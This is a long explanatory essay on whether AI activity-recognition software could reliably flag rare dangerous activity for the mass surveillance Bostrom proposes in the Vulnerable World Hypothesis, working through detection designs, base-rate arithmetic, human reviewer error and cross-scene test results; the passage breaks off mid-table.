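# How reliable is AI action recognition for catching rare and dangerous activity?

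## What activity recognition is and what enforcement would ask of it

Action recognition, also called activity recognition, is software that labels what a person is doing from video or from sensors such as a phone's accelerometer. Engineers have built it to count steps, call for help when an elderly person falls, index sports footage and alert guards to a fight on a station platform. Most of these tasks involve actions common enough to provide thousands of training examples.

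Some writers have proposed a much harder job, which is for AI to watch everyone's behaviour continuously so that the police could step in while a person is still preparing a mass-casualty attack. On present evidence the technology could not do this, which is a separate question from whether anyone should want it to. Software recognises familiar actions in familiar settings well, but its accuracy drops in new places, on actions outside its training and against people who try to evade it. Attackers are also so rare that nearly all the alarms would concern innocent people. The evidence is stronger for narrower jobs, such as matching faces against a short watchlist.

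### The proposal and its price

The best-known version of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can do little to prevent crimes, the world can do little to govern itself as a whole, and human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's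 population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The case for surveillance rests on the failure of the alternatives. Suppose nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Secrecy would fail because other people would rediscover the method. Controlling the materials would fail if they were already everywhere, and the threat of punishment would not deter someone who accepts being caught. The remaining option is to stop people while they prepare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred, which in 2019 meant at least 7,700 people. A system that stopped 99 in every 100 of them would still let at least 77 through, each able, in the thought experiment, to destroy a city. Bostrom therefore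 insists that preventive policing would need "extremely high reliability".

The paper illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck. The tag has microphones and cameras that point in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted sound and video. AI algorithms classify the wearer's activities and hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens, then decides whether to speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. In a variant described in a footnote, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised clip and vote, and the authorities receive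 it if at least ten of them think it needs a closer look. Another note suggests fitting tags only to people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

Bostrom supposes that the cost of monitoring one person might fall to $140 a year, in which case the scheme could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. He gives no breakdown of the figure. A 2019 article, which someone reposted to a mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, misreported it as the price of one tag. For 7.7 billion people, $140 each comes to about $1.08 trillion a year, or some 1.2 per cent of the roughly $88 trillion that the world produced in 2019 at market exchange rates. The share is below 1 per cent if one measures output by purchasing power, which puts world output above $130 trillion.

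Later estimates cover the cost of the software alone. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) imagined an AI model processing one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras. At 1,000 tokens a frame (tokens are the units by which AI companies charge) and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year, or roughly $315 a camera. That is more than twice the Panopticon's whole budget for a person, and one still every ten seconds shows little of what somebody's hands are doing. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, estimated that streaming video to one commercial model costs roughly ten cents an hour, or $876 a year for a continuous feed. But Patel, who wrote to warn against such surveillance, expects the price of any given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each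 year, and at anything near that rate cost will not be a lasting obstacle.

Accuracy might be an obstacle. The vignette depends on software picking out suspicious activity, and the paper supports this by citing rapid advances in AI content analysis, but it gives no error rate. Bostrom writes that feasibility depends on how long the preparation takes, how observable the actions are, and whether they can be distinguished from behaviour that society does not want to prohibit. He thinks it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable part of the range of such threats. For that to be true, preparation must leave a visible trace that differs from ordinary work, and software must be able to detect it in any home or workshop on earth, early enough for someone to intervene. The paper reaches no overall verdict on building the system, and it suggests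 starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key materials and monitoring scientists inside laboratories.

Most of the replies, even the hostile ones, assume that the recognition works. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, write that AI systems will notice shoplifting, littering and jaywalking and report them at once. They object that people under such a regime will stop experimenting and dissenting. Patel argues that surveillance has lacked the manpower to watch the feeds, and that AI supplies it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic and asks whether one could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would both protect liberties and detect catastrophic risks. Any such guarantee would have to cover missed plots and false alarms, but Nielsen leaves the design for later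 work.

Critics of the proposal have mostly argued about politics. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state may raise the risk of catastrophe, and points out that states have committed many of history's deadliest massacres within their own borders. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and reduce the number of people whom totalitarianism radicalises. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, relaxes the scheme's assumptions one by one and concludes that, as things stand, it is not a good idea. Effectiveness deserves more attention than it has had, because the arguments on both sides depend on it. If the software misses plots, surveillance loses the benefit its defenders claim, and a public that wrongly trusts it may neglect other precautions.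 If it mostly flags innocent people, they cannot avoid trouble by conforming, so the harm differs from the one that Schneier and Penney fear. Stanley and Brewer both consider the harms of surveillance that works and of surveillance that fails, and Brewer adds that image classifiers have been easy to attack.

### How video becomes a flag

A flag is an alert that the system raises for a person to check. For nearly every flag, the software computes a score for a stretch of video and compares it with a threshold. Designs differ in where the score comes from.

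The most established design is a classifier with a fixed list of actions. Engineers write the list, say running, falling and fighting, and collect labelled clips of each. The software cuts incoming video into clips a few seconds long, and a neural network turns each clip into a feature vector, a string of numbers that summarises its shapes and motion. A final layer computes a score *s*ₖ for each action *k* and converts the scores into probabilities:

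*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network until it gives the correct label a high probability. In use, the system raises a flag when the probability of an action it is looking for passes a set threshold. Often the probability must pass the threshold in several consecutive clips, so that a single odd moment does not trigger a flag.

Because the formula always makes the probabilities add up to one across the listed actions, the model must score a man folding a deckchair as some mixture of running, falling and fighting. Engineers can add a class for all other actions, but it covers only the kinds for which they had footage. A cruder, related design uses no action labels. An object detector draws boxes around people and bags, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, and a hand-written rule fires when, for example, a bag has stood alone for a minute.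 Stanley describes the older commercial products as limited to a narrow set of objects and often poor at finding even those.

Video anomaly detection dispenses with the list of dangerous actions. The software learns what is usual in a scene and flags whatever departs from it. Engineers supply footage of ordinary days. One method trains a network to predict the next frame and takes the size of its error as the score. Another stores the feature vectors of normal clips and scores a new clip *x* by its distance from the nearest of them:

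*a*(*x*) = minᵢ *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *f* is the network that produces feature vectors, the *x*ᵢ are the stored normal clips and *d* is a measure of distance. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a newer variant that isolates objects and their interactions, uses a language model that accepts images to describe each in words, and compares the descriptions with a stored set for normal activity. A guard can then read a description of what was odd.

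Either way, the score measures how unfamiliar an activity is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A brass band crossing a car park will score higher than a thief who walks like everybody else. With a fixed camera, the software can learn what is usual for one scene in a few weeks. The freedom tag is worn around the neck and has no fixed scene, so "usual" has to mean usual for the wearer's life, which a new job, a holiday or a new baby would change.

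The third design is the vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and answers questions about them in words. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the shift from single-purpose video models to general ones of this sort. The software samples frames from the video, an encoder turns them into feature vectors, and a connector converts those vectors into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then processes the converted frames with a written question, such as "Is anyone climbing the fence?", and generates an answer. The system can raise a flag when the answer is yes, or when the probability the model assigns to "yes" passes a threshold.

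Vision-language models are flexible because they also learn from text. In Stanley's example, a model that has never been shown a picture of a zebra may still find one in a video because it has learned from text that a zebra resembles a horse with stripes. This flexibility also lets an operator ask for an alert "if someone is behaving suspiciously", which leaves the interpretation of "suspiciously" to the model. Vision-language models can also misjudge spatial relations, miscount, ignore part of an instruction or describe things that are not there. Stanley takes these faults from the technical literature, but they belong to an early generation of the models, and newer ones are much more capable. The amount of video a model can process at once is also limited. Qwen3-VL, one of the models in the survey by Wu and colleagues, accepts 256,000 tokens at a time, which is about 43 minutes of video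 at Patel's 1,000 tokens a frame and one frame every ten seconds. Compression and external memory can extend that span, but someone has to decide what the system should keep, and when activity is spread over days, an important detail may look trivial when it first appears.

Wu and colleagues treat any video as a partial and lossy observation of the world, and this limit applies to all of these designs. A camera records the bottle in a person's hand, but it may not record what is inside, and it does not record why the person picked it up.

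Wearable sensors work much like the fixed-list classifier. A phone or watch measures acceleration and rotation many times a second, software cuts the readings into windows of a few seconds, and a classifier labels each window with an activity such as walking, climbing stairs or cycling. The sensors don't need light or a line of sight, and they suit whole-body movements. Their readings carry little information about which object someone is handling, so in a scheme like the Panopticon they could only supplement the cameras.

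Designers can also chain these parts. A detector that is cheap to run screens everything, a more expensive model re-examines the clips it flags, and a person reviews only the clips that the second model also flags. This saves money and human attention, but the later stages cannot recover a clip that the first one discarded.

### How to score a detector

All the usual measures of performance come from one table of counts. Suppose testers run a detector on 10,000 clips, of which 100 show something dangerous.

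| | Dangerous clips | Harmless clips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of clips that are dangerous, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Recall is the share of dangerous clips that the system flags, 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it flags by mistake, 198 of 9,900, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 278, or about 29 per cent. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single column of the table, so they can stay the same when danger becomes rarer, but precision uses both columns and falls with the base rate. Accuracy, the share of all clips that the system gets right, is nearly useless for rare events, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, more than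 this detector's 97.8 per cent.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either *P* or *R* is low. In the example it is 0.42. Precision depends on how common dangerous activity is, so an F1 score from a test set in which a tenth of the clips are dangerous is a poor guide to performance on a street where almost none are.

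These figures describe one operating point, set by the alarm threshold, which determines both recall and the false-positive rate. A stricter threshold might flag 50 of the dangerous clips and only 20 of the harmless ones. Recall would drop to 50 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.2 per cent, while precision would rise to 71 per cent. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a random dangerous clip above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

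Researchers like ROC-AUC because it does not depend on a threshold, but a guard has to use one. Suppose a detector scores 5 per cent of harmless clips above every dangerous clip, and all the other harmless clips below every dangerous one. Its ROC-AUC is a high 0.95, but in the test above it would raise 495 false flags before its first correct one. For rare events, the part of the curve that matters is the far left, where there are very few false positives, and an average over the whole curve can hide poor performance there.

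Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This is close to an operating point for imprisonment, with a precision of about 1 per cent. Most flags would lead to something milder, such as a call from an officer, and a society might accept a lower precision for those.

The table does not separate correct flags that are useful from correct flags that are not. For example, the software may correctly report a person running on a platform when that person is just running for a train. A flag is operationally relevant if it is both correct and worth acting on. Testers who count every correct label as a success will report higher precision than the guards experience.

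### Four demands of enforcement

A freedom tag goes wherever its wearer goes, so the software would have to work in kitchens, barns and workshops that aren't in any training footage. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. A shop can spend a month adjusting its cameras to its own aisles, but a worldwide system would have to achieve its stated error rates from the start, while handling new rooms, lighting and ways of doing familiar things every hour.

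The software would also have to detect actions it was not trained on. The hypothesis concerns technologies that do not exist yet, so there may be no footage of the dangerous activity. Open-set recognition is the ability to recognise known actions and detect when an action belongs to no known class. A vision-language model eases the problem because a written description can replace example clips, but somebody must first know what to describe. The software would then have to distinguish the dangerous activity from harmless ones that are also new to it, such as when someone takes up beekeeping, repairs an old radio or cooks from an unfamiliar recipe.

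Everyone in the Panopticon knows about the tag, so the people it is meant to catch, who are by definition not deterred by punishment, also have good reason to look ordinary. In most experiments, volunteers act in full view of the camera, so the recall researchers measure is better treated as an upper limit than as a prediction. Under the proposal, an officer can ask the wearer for a better view, but this is only a partial solution, because coats, darkness and crowds obscure cameras all day long and each request uses up an officer's time.

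Because each review takes time, the system must raise few enough flags for people to check. Lowering the threshold to catch unfamiliar or disguised activity also flags more harmless clips. If an officer needs five minutes to review a feed and decide, they can clear 96 flags in an eight-hour shift without a break. Any more must wait, and a scheme meant to interrupt an attack in preparation fails if the relevant flag is reviewed too late.

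## The arithmetic of looking for very rare events

How many flags an officer has to check, and how many of them are genuine, depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule combines the three. Call them π, *R* and *F*, and let the system watch *N* people. It raises *N*π*R* genuine flags and *N*(1 − π)*F* false ones. Precision *P* is the genuine flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels:

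*P* = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

In the test with 10,000 clips, π was 0.01, *R* was 0.8 and *F* was 0.02, which gives the same 29 per cent as before.

Suppose the system watches 1 billion people, of whom 100 are preparing an attack. Over a year it flags 90 of the 100, and it wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent people. That error rate is assumed to keep the numbers round; measured counts come from tests on unfamiliar cameras and from public trials in France and London. The system therefore produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.09 per cent, or one correct flag in about 1,100.

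The same rule in terms of odds shows where the trouble lies:

*P* / (1 − *P*) = π / (1 − π) × *R* / *F*

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by *R*/*F*, here 9,000. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only from one in 10 million to about nine in 10,000. Perfect recall would barely help, since it would add only ten genuine flags to about 100,000. For one flag in ten to be genuine, the system could raise only 810 false flags a year, or about 8 per 10 million person-years. False flags would have to become more than 120 times rarer without any loss of recall.

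If one person in a million were a plotter, the low end of Bostrom's guess, the same system would correctly flag 900 plotters and miss 100. Its precision would be 0.9 per cent.

Most people have poor intuition about detecting very rare events. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting the test. Axelsson, a computer-security researcher, admits that the result surprised him too.

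### Years, days and seconds

An error rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies what is being counted, such as errors per person per year or errors per decision. The example allowed one false flag per 10,000 people a year. If the software instead judges each person once a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise 100,000 false flags a day, or 36.5 million a year. If it judges each person every second at the same error rate, it will raise 100,000 false flags a second and flag each person about once every three hours on average.

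To keep the total at 100,000 errors a year, a system that makes one decision per person per day can make only one error in 3.65 million decisions. A system that decides every second can make only one in about 315 billion. An error rate that looks low per clip can therefore still produce far too many errors over a year.

These sums count flags, which outnumber separate incidents. Errors in neighbouring seconds usually have the same cause, and engineers can merge a burst of them into one flag. Someone has to decide how much data makes up one event before anyone can say whether a detector caught or missed it. Axelsson calls this the unit-of-analysis problem.

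Frequent decisions also help, because a plotter who prepares for weeks gives the system many chances to detect the plot. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of flagging a plotter on any given day, the chance of at least one flag over 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. Operators could then wait for a second flag before acting. Requiring two flags within the 30 days would lower recall to 82 per cent, but it would also cut the share of innocent people who qualify from 0.3 per cent to about one in 230,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related approach for computer networks, where acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Its waiting-time policies are a compromise between the two.

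Errors on different days won't be independent, although all of this assumes they are. Someone whose new beehives trigger a flag on Monday will probably trigger another on Tuesday. Out of a billion people, the system would flag about 3 million innocent people at least once in the 30 days. If errors were independent, about 4,350 of them would be flagged twice. But if just one in a hundred of the 3 million was flagged for something they do regularly, about 30,000 more would be flagged twice. Misses will repeat too. If a plotter works where the camera has no useful view, the system is no more likely to catch them in a month than in a day.

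### The case against

Axelsson made the base-rate argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions that leave ten records each. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. A detector that catches 70 per cent of intrusions and raises a false alarm on one event in 100,000 would have a precision of 58 per cent. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, even a detector that caught every intrusion would give the security officer 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention at a much lower rate of false alarms, because studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false.

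Axelsson then compared published test results with the standard of one in 100,000. The anomaly detectors he reviewed all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best detectors that worked from a list of known attacks came close to the standard, though in one large evaluation detection fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. The software is obsolete, so these figures can't be used to judge a modern video model. The arithmetic still applies, and the base rate in a search for mass killers is far less favorable, at one plotter in 10 million people compared with one hostile event in 50,000 at Axelsson's site.

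Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, applied the argument to terrorism. Jonas was a scientist at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They criticized software that searches purchase, travel and phone records for signs of a coming attack. They cited the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a 99 per cent accurate search of 300 million Americans would name about 3 million people as potential terrorists. The 99 per cent is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. With one error in 10,000, the same search would name about 30,000 people.

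Their other argument is harder to answer with better software. Banks can train fraud detectors on thousands of known frauds a year, and shops can learn from millions of purchases. But major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently, so there is no pattern to learn. They argue that anomaly detection would not solve this problem, because terrorists could defeat it by behaving as normally as possible.

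Jonas and Harper support this with a case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, wrote a program to pick likely terrorists out of the American population, using ethnicity and religion among other traits. His final list had 1,200 names, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper dismiss this as a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent, but that figure is the share of listed people who were not hijackers. In the terms used here, the list had a precision of 0.4 per cent and a false-positive rate, measured over 300 million people, of about four in a million. The chance that a given person was a hijacker was one in 16 million in the whole population and one in 240 on the list. An agency would be very glad to have such a list before an attack, even though this one missed 14 of the 19 hijackers. But Asher wrote the program after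 the attackers and their methods were known, so its performance shows only how well a filter can fit a plot that has already happened.

Two years later, the US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar verdict. Its committee judged that identifying terrorists automatically, by data mining "or any other known methodology", was neither feasible nor a desirable goal for developers. Commercial tools worked on well-structured data and improved through constant use, whereas terrorists would be hiding. The committee thought behavioural observation should serve at most as a first screen, to choose people for further investigation. It also found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the government's existing programs for detecting terrorist activity in databases. The judgement about feasibility covered the methods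 known in 2008 and needs testing again on current systems, but better models would not fix the lack of evaluation.

### What the checks would cost

A defender of surveillance can accept every number in the worked example and still want the system. If each of the 100,000 false flags takes ten hours to check, checking them all would take a million hours a year, or roughly 560 full-time investigators working about 1,780 hours each. Even at $200,000 a year each, they would cost $112 million, less than a thousandth of the $140 billion needed for the Panopticon to watch a billion people at Bostrom's price. Finding each genuine plotter would take about six investigator-years, a small expense if one of those plotters could destroy a city.

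Low precision alone is therefore not an objection when the next step is a ten-hour check that the subject may never notice. Taipale (2007) responded to the Cato paper in testimony to the US Senate, defending the need for predictive tools in counterterrorism and arguing that designers could reconcile them with privacy.

The defence depends on ten hours being enough to tell a plotter from an innocent person, and the investigation is itself a test with its own error rates. If investigators correctly identified 90 per cent of the plotters who reached them and wrongly suspected 1 per cent of the innocent, they would end the year with 81 plotters and 1,000 innocent people under suspicion. That precision of 7.5 per cent is much better than 0.09 per cent, but it is still a poor basis for arrests, and the next step would have to be more intrusive. The defence also depends on the error rate of one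 in 10,000 being annual. If it is daily and nobody merges repeat flags on the same person, the job takes about 205,000 investigators.

Another way to raise precision is to watch a smaller group in which plotters are more common. If a group of 100,000 people, such as those with access to a dangerous material, contains one plotter, the base rate is one in 100,000, a hundred times higher than before. With the same recall and error rate, the system would raise ten false flags a year and an average of 0.9 genuine ones, so about one flag in twelve would be genuine. One investigator could check all of them in under three weeks.

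| Scheme | False flags a year | Genuine flags a year | Precision | Investigators, at ten hours a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion people, one error per 10,000 a year | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 560 |
| The same, one error per 10,000 a day | 36.5 million | 90 | 0.0002% | 205,000 |
| The same, 8.1 errors per 10 million a year | 810 | 90 | 10% | 5 |
| 100,000 people with one plotter, one error per 10,000 a year | 10 | 0.9 | 8% | less than 0.1 |

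The last row makes the narrow scheme look better than it is, because it leaves out the difficulty of drawing up the list. To cover all 100 plotters at that base rate, the authorities would need a list of 10 million people, 1 per cent of the population, that included every plotter. Choosing those people is itself a detection task, with its own recall and false-positive rate. If only 40 of the plotters are on the list, a system with a recall of 0.9 can catch at most 36. Narrowing works best when only an identifiable group could carry out the attack, such as people with access to a particular laboratory. It does little against Bostrom's imagined weapon made from common materials.

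Jonas and Harper also recommend narrowing the search, by starting from known suspects and tracing their connections. They point out that American agencies suspected two of the hijackers before the attacks. Continuous monitoring might still add something to such an inquiry, but most of the increase in the base rate would come from the conventional lead.

### Measuring a miss rate without real cases

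These calculations all assumed a recall of 0.9, but recall is hard to measure because there are hardly any dangerous cases to test on. The false-positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because innocent people are plentiful and a pilot scheme can count how often it flags them.

Staged trials are the usual substitute. Suppose that testers run *n* independent trials and the system misses none. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record, by the usual 95 per cent standard, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

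(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The surgeons Eypasch, Lefering et al. (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to colleagues who read that an operation had caused no complications. They advised using it for more than 30 cases. Thirty operations without complications are compatible with a complication rate as high as 10 per cent.

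Showing that a detector misses fewer than 5 per cent of plots therefore takes about 60 realistic trials without a miss, or 93 trials with one miss. Bostrom's hypothetical system, which stops 99 plotters in 100, would need about 300 trials without a miss just to support a claim about its miss rate.

The main difficulty is making the trials realistic. The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the plots the system will meet. Having sixty volunteers follow one script in one room is closer to repeating a single trial 60 times, and the results show very little about how the system would handle a different plan in a different building. Testers also do not know what to stage for a technology that nobody has invented.

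Whether a clean record justifies more optimism than the upper limit suggests depends partly on what the analyst already knows. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine that knowledge with the record by choosing a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs before the test. It warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results, and that using a cautious upper limit in a later decision may backfire. After 60 clean trials, for example, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give expected miss rates of 1.6 and 0.8 per cent. An analyst who started out expecting a miss rate of about 20 per cent, with the confidence that ten earlier trials would justify, would end at 2.9 per cent. This approach makes uncertainty explicit, but with so few trials the answer still depends heavily on the starting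 belief.

Running the system for years would not settle how reliably it detects plotters. The authorities would learn about the plotters it flagged and those it missed who went on to attack, but seldom about those it missed who lost their nerve or failed. A year without attacks could result from excellent detection or from nobody trying.

### Human reviewers and rare targets

The Panopticon relies on freedom officers to sort the genuine flags from the rest, but people also do worse when their target is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred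 did.

People miss rare targets more because of how they decide than because of fatigue or poor eyesight. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, the criterion moved towards "no" by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data and the less precise studies reported larger effects. The latter can be a sign of publication bias.

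A stricter criterion is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, because a doubtful shape is probably harmless when targets are rare. In a search for mass killers, a miss is vastly worse. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when observers learned after every image whether they were right. A freedom officer who hears the outcome of each case would learn, on average, that the person was innocent in about 1,100 cases for every case in which the person was not.

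Most of those experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images, whereas genuine cases make up 0.09 per cent of the flags in the worked example. The closest evidence at that level is *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), a study of millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The comparison with flags is loose because these frequencies are for each particular item, not for illegal items overall, and because players face no real penalty for missing a bomb.

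Rarity affects professionals too. Wolfe's group later tested newly trained airport screeners with five sets of X-rayed bags, of which only the fourth held many banned objects. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. In a simulation of multi-camera surveillance, which is closer to the officer's job, participants who saw two threats in two hours missed about 45 per cent of them, as FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports.

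The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. An officer with ten hours and a case file also has far more time and information than someone glancing at an image, so the laboratory figures apply best to the first quick look, when an officer decides whether a flag deserves more time.

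Remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the ordinary displays. Adding known targets, either in bursts or scattered through the work, raised detection without raising false alarms. Many airports already scatter targets in a similar way by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

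A monitoring station could plant staged clips in the same way, which would also let it continually measure its officers' performance. But in a second experiment, where students looked for both a T and an O, Becker and colleagues found that planting letters mainly helped students find whichever letter was planted most often. Planted clips would therefore mainly help officers notice the kinds of plots that somebody had thought to stage.

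Reviewers can also err by trusting the machine too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced. A system whose flags are nearly all false would not earn that trust. Officers would more likely dismiss everything, as Axelsson predicted. Excessive trust becomes a danger if the software also clears people, or if it explains each flag so fluently that the officer stops looking at the video. In either case, the officer's check depends on the software, so their error rates are not independent.

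### Four steps to a catch

Detection is only part of stopping an attack. A sensor must observe the revealing activity, the software must recognise it, someone must act on the flag, and the intervention must come in time. The chance of a catch is the product of the four:

*P*(catch) = *P*(observed) × *P*(recognised | observed) × *P*(acted on | observed and recognised) × *P*(stopped in time | all three)

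The vertical bar means "given that", and it is needed because the steps affect one another. The third term has to be measured on flags as rare and as ambiguous as the ones officers would really see, not taken from a balanced laboratory test. Of the 90 genuine flags in the worked example, reviewers would act on about 84 if they missed as few as Wolfe's volunteers did when half the images held a target. They would act on 63 at the miss rate for one target in a hundred images, and on 24 at the detection rate for the game's rarest items. The true figure for officers is unknown.

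Changes that strengthen one step can weaken another. Waiting for a second flag makes each case more convincing to the officer but uses up days the police may need. In some plots, the activity may become easy to recognise only when the preparation is nearly complete, so a system can have a high recognition rate but a low chance of stopping the attack.

If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds 66 per cent of the time, and 34 of the 100 plotters get through. The chain would stop 99 in every 100 only if each step succeeded about 99.75 per cent of the time, or failed once in 400. By the rule of three, showing that a single step is this reliable would take about 1,200 realistic trials without a failure.

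## Experiments on new cameras, people and places

All of these calculations treat recall and the false-positive rate as fixed, but both change when the same system is used on another street or by another wearer. To measure the change without waiting for an attack, researchers train a system on footage from some places or people and test it on others. The experiments use ordinary activities, such as cycling, cooking and loading a car. The software has been trained on these activities, and only the surroundings, the person or the camera are new. Actions missing from the training footage pose a further problem.

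### An unfamiliar camera

Researchers usually train and test a video anomaly detector on the same scene, and they often report a ROC-AUC above 0.85. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) used four public datasets to measure how much of that performance remains when the scene changes. Ped1 and Ped2 show pedestrian walkways, where the anomalies include bicycles and carts. Avenue shows a campus where people sometimes run or throw things, and ShanghaiTech covers several scenes on another campus. Each dataset has training footage without anomalies and test footage with the anomalous frames labeled.

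The detector uses an image encoder, *f*, to compare each new frame *x* with stored normal frames. The anomaly score depends on the five stored frames *x*ᵢ that resemble the new one most:

*a*(*x*) = 1 − (1/5) Σᵢ cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*ᵢ))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so a frame unlike anything in the store gets a high score. Rashidi used four encoders already trained by other groups and left them unchanged, or "frozen". Four encoders, four sources of normal footage and four test sets make 64 combinations, and in 48 of them the training and test footage came from different datasets.

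The mean ROC-AUC was 0.704 within a dataset and 0.499, no better than guessing, across datasets. What the detector had learned about one scene was, on average, useless in another. These are the scores for DINOv2, the encoder that did best on familiar scenes:

| Test footage | Normal footage from Ped1 | Normal footage from Ped2 | Normal footage from Avenue | Normal footage from ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
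| Ped1 | 0.688 | 0.484 | 0.462 | 0.540 |
| Ped2 | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.570 | 0.714 |
| Avenue | 0.436 | 0.391 | 0.625 | 0.486 |
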